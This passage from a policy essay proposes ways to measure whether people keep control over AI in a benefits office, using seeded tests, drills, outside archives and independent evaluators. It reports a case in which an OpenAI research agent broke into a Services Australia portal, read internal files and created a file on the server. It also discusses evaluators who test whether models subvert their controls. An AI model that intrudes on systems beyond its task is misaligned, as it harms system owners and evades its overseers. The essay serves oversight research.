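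To distinguish the two, the panel would also have to review recommendations that caseworkers accepted. In a random sample of 500, it would find about 2 errors in the first case and about 43 in the second. Panel members would sometimes disagree about the right answer, so two of them should decide each claim separately, and the record should include how often they differ.

The invented claims in the seeded tests may be easier or harder than real ones, but the panel's findings provide a check. If caseworkers catch 80% of planted errors but only 30% of the real errors the panel finds, the planted ones are too easy. With 400 tests a quarter, chance would typically move the office's result by no more than 5 percentage points either way, so a large decline would be detectable.

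The drill tests whether the office has enough caseworkers to manage without AI, which ordinary operation never reveals. If 500 claims arrive each working day and a caseworker can decide 10 a day without AI, the office needs 50 caseworkers to keep up. With only 20 left, it would fall behind by 300 claims a day and have a backlog of 3,000 after two working weeks. A one-day drill would expose the shortage but not show how long it would take to hire and train 30 more people.

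Recovery could be harder if every office had stopped training caseworkers. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes an economic model in which very accurate AI gives people less reason to learn for themselves, which erodes a community's shared knowledge. The model has a tipping point for that knowledge. It is theoretical, but it shows why a successful drill in one office may overstate how well a whole country could recover, since that office might borrow experts from another. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations keep the expertise needed to restore human decision-making and test whether they could do so.

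Analysts should measure claimants' outcomes separately from human control, because outcomes can improve while control declines. Appeals alone would miss people who were wrongly refused, did not understand why, and gave up, so the survey should include claimants who never appealed. If offices adopted the AI at different times, preferably in random order, analysts could compare early and late adopters to separate the AI's effects from those of a recession or a change in the law.

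### The Medicare portal breach

A government that waits for AI companies to report problems may learn of them late. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs one such case from emails and text messages that an Australian minister tabled in parliament on 23 November 2026. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

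OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, up to 54 days after it occurred, following a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at least 29 days after documenting the breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* counts from 18 June, the US date of the breach. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email.

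OpenAI said the delay between discovery and notification was due to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But the portal stayed online until 15 September, 88 days after the breach, and another intruder might have found the same flaw before then.

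A law requiring companies to report a breach within three days of discovering it would have saved about 26 of those days, but it would not have shortened the longest delay, which came before OpenAI documented the breach. Services Australia could in principle have noticed the intrusion on its own server at any time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation would examine why government systems had missed it.

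The government also contributed to the delay. OpenAI had written to an inbox for public tip-offs that staff checked once a day, and the agency took until 15 September to confirm the flaw. On 18 September the agency's head of cybersecurity wrote that he would seek OpenAI's agreement not to publish anything about the breach without mutual consent. Public bodies can have their own reasons to control publication, so a record that depended on their permission would not be independent either.

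The breach was also unusually easy to disclose, because it happened on a particular morning and left evidence on a server. A gradual loss of control might involve no incident to report. A company could disclose every breach promptly and still publish nothing about whether caseworkers were becoming less able to correct its system.

### What independence requires

An outside body should hold the raw data from the start. If only the benefits office or its AI supplier has a copy, that organisation could delete records or summarise them in a way that hides a problem. The office could send its decision logs to a public archive every day, along with a digital fingerprint of each file. This is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The fingerprint would reveal later tampering but not decisions that the office never logged. Archivists could look for those by matching the logs to benefit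 payments and refusal letters.

Definitions have to stay the same for years. If "human decision" first means that a caseworker read the file and later means only that a caseworker clicked "approve", the record could show steady human control while control disappeared. When a definition must change, analysts should apply the old and new versions to the same claims for a time, just as Mauna Loa would need a long overlap with any replacement station.

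A second instrument should measure the same thing using different data. For example, a survey could ask claimants whether they had managed to reach someone who could change a decision, and analysts could compare their answers with the office's logs. Reanalysing the same logs would not count.

The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked identical from outside, but a treaty banned only the SS-20. Arms inspectors could tell them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that trained experts can check such measurements against objective standards, but that no comparable method exists for predicting harm from an AI system. Human control over a benefits office is easier to observe in one respect, because outsiders can witness the result of a drill or a seeded test.

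The people who keep the record need funding that neither the AI supplier nor the office can withdraw after a bad result. Keeling's series was successful but fragile because it depended on two- and three-year grants. A long-term grant from parliament, with a fixed sum set aside for calibration and overlaps, would offer more protection.

They also need the right to publish on a fixed schedule without the developer's consent. The developer could still ask them to remove personal data or details that would help an attacker, but an outside referee should decide disputed cases. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included a useful partial safeguard in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.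 Readers still have to trust METR's judgement, but they know more than they would if redactions were undisclosed.

### Outside access in December 2026

Independent evaluators now work inside two leading AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving access similar to an employee's and would publish its results. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

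Embedding outside evaluators in an AI company improves on testing a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the gravest risks arise while the company is using a model internally, before release, and that many depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. An evaluator who sees only the final version can't check whether the company's monitoring covers every place where its staff use AI.

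But the arrangements are short and narrow. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, testing whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will analyse models during training, and METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. These projects could find serious faults in AI systems, but they do not measure whether people in a benefits office, or most of the companies' other customers, can still correct or replace those systems.

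Evaluators and companies have also disagreed about who controls publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions. It said that returning evaluators now control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over whole reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Apollo Research secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

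Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but argues that the pilots fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. His criticism is supported by the fact that OpenAI gives assessors access to some internal resources, depending on what each evaluation needs. A company has legitimate reasons to limit access to its most valuable secrets, but assessors must then rely on the company to judge correctly what they need.

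Money and personal risk can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay directly for an evaluation by the consultancy Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, staff who fear dismissal are less likely to tell an evaluator where to look.

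The law does not yet fill these gaps. The United States has no federal law requiring independent audits of leading AI developers. Companies promised in a White House accord to use outside auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary. Australia plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. California has sued OpenAI over what it says are 80 incidents showing a loss of control. A lawsuit can force a company to produce documents, but it concerns particular past events and cannot replace regular measurements.

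The European Union has stronger legal powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. These powers could uncover faults that a company would rather not disclose, but they cover the developer's obligations and the risks of its models, not how vigilant the models' users are. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses, which include deciding benefit claims, do not apply yet. When they do, public bodies will have to keep the logs of AI systems used in these ways for at least six months. Six months of logs could not reveal a decline over ten years, so an outside archive would have to copy them before the public bodies deleted them.

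Official surveys come closest to a lasting, independent record, but the US Census Bureau's question about whether a firm uses AI measures exposure to AI rather than control over it. *Tracking AI Influence*, a public website that gathers indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and other parts of society, has a similar limitation. The bureau could also ask how long a firm could continue its main work if its AI systems stopped. Managers might guess badly, so survey staff would need to check some answers against drills in which firms work without those systems.

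### Objections to measuring control

Control may be too vague to measure. Chin and colleagues complain that even extensive discussions of losing control rarely define it, and stress that it depends on whose control and at what level. In the benefits office, an AI system that applies a new policy overnight might give a minister more control while caseworkers and claimants lose it.

Rival definitions can also give opposite answers. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) measures a person's power by how many goals they could attain and how reliably. If someone can choose with certainty among *k* goals, the measure is the base-2 logarithm of *k*, so going from four goals to eight raises it from 2 to 3. An AI member on a committee could raise this number by helping people achieve more, while also reducing the number of human-only coalitions. Boudreaux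 himself says AI has in many ways increased his agency, because he can now build apps and simulations.

This is a good reason not to publish a single national score for "human control", but a weaker objection to the benefits record, which measures narrower things. People who disagree about what control means can still agree on whether an office caught 80% of planted errors last year and 40% this year.

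Managers could game the indicators. If the government rewarded a high overturn rate, they could tell caseworkers to overturn more recommendations at random. The panel would detect this because many of the changes would be wrong. Staff might also leak the invented claims or rehearse for drills, so it would help to keep the claims and drill dates secret. Attaching penalties to a result encourages cheating, but the result may change nothing if it has no consequences. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. One compromise would be to use some tests to judge an office and others only for research.

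AI systems may also produce the record. An office with millions of logs would probably use AI to sort them. If the same model recommended decisions and classified the logs, one fault could affect both tasks. People should therefore read a random sample of the raw logs. A sample of 1,000 is nearly as informative about a billion logs as about a million, because its precision depends on its size and hardly at all on the total number of logs. But small samples can easily miss rare events. If 1,000 logs contain no serious failure, the true rate could still be about 3 in 1,000.

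An outside archive would pose a serious privacy risk, because benefit files contain medical histories and thieves would have another place to steal them from. Archivists could reduce the risk by removing names, keeping full files only for sampled claims, and letting analysts work only in a secure room. An office that decides 10,000 claims a month would have to decide almost 7% of them again to review 500 accepted recommendations and 180 overturned ones. A national agency that decides 100,000 a month could use a sample of the same size and review less than 1%, but it would then learn little about any single branch.

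Some people doubt that gradual disempowerment is likely. Even if they are right, the benefits record would reveal wrongful refusals and show whether the office could survive a long failure of its AI supplier. It could also provide evidence for their view, provided that analysts decide beforehand what would count. For example, if the AI took on a growing share of the work for ten years while caseworkers caught as many errors as before and could still take over within a week, that would be good evidence that delegation had not weakened control in that office. Testing the wider argument of Kulveit and colleagues would take similar records from firms, legislatures and the media.
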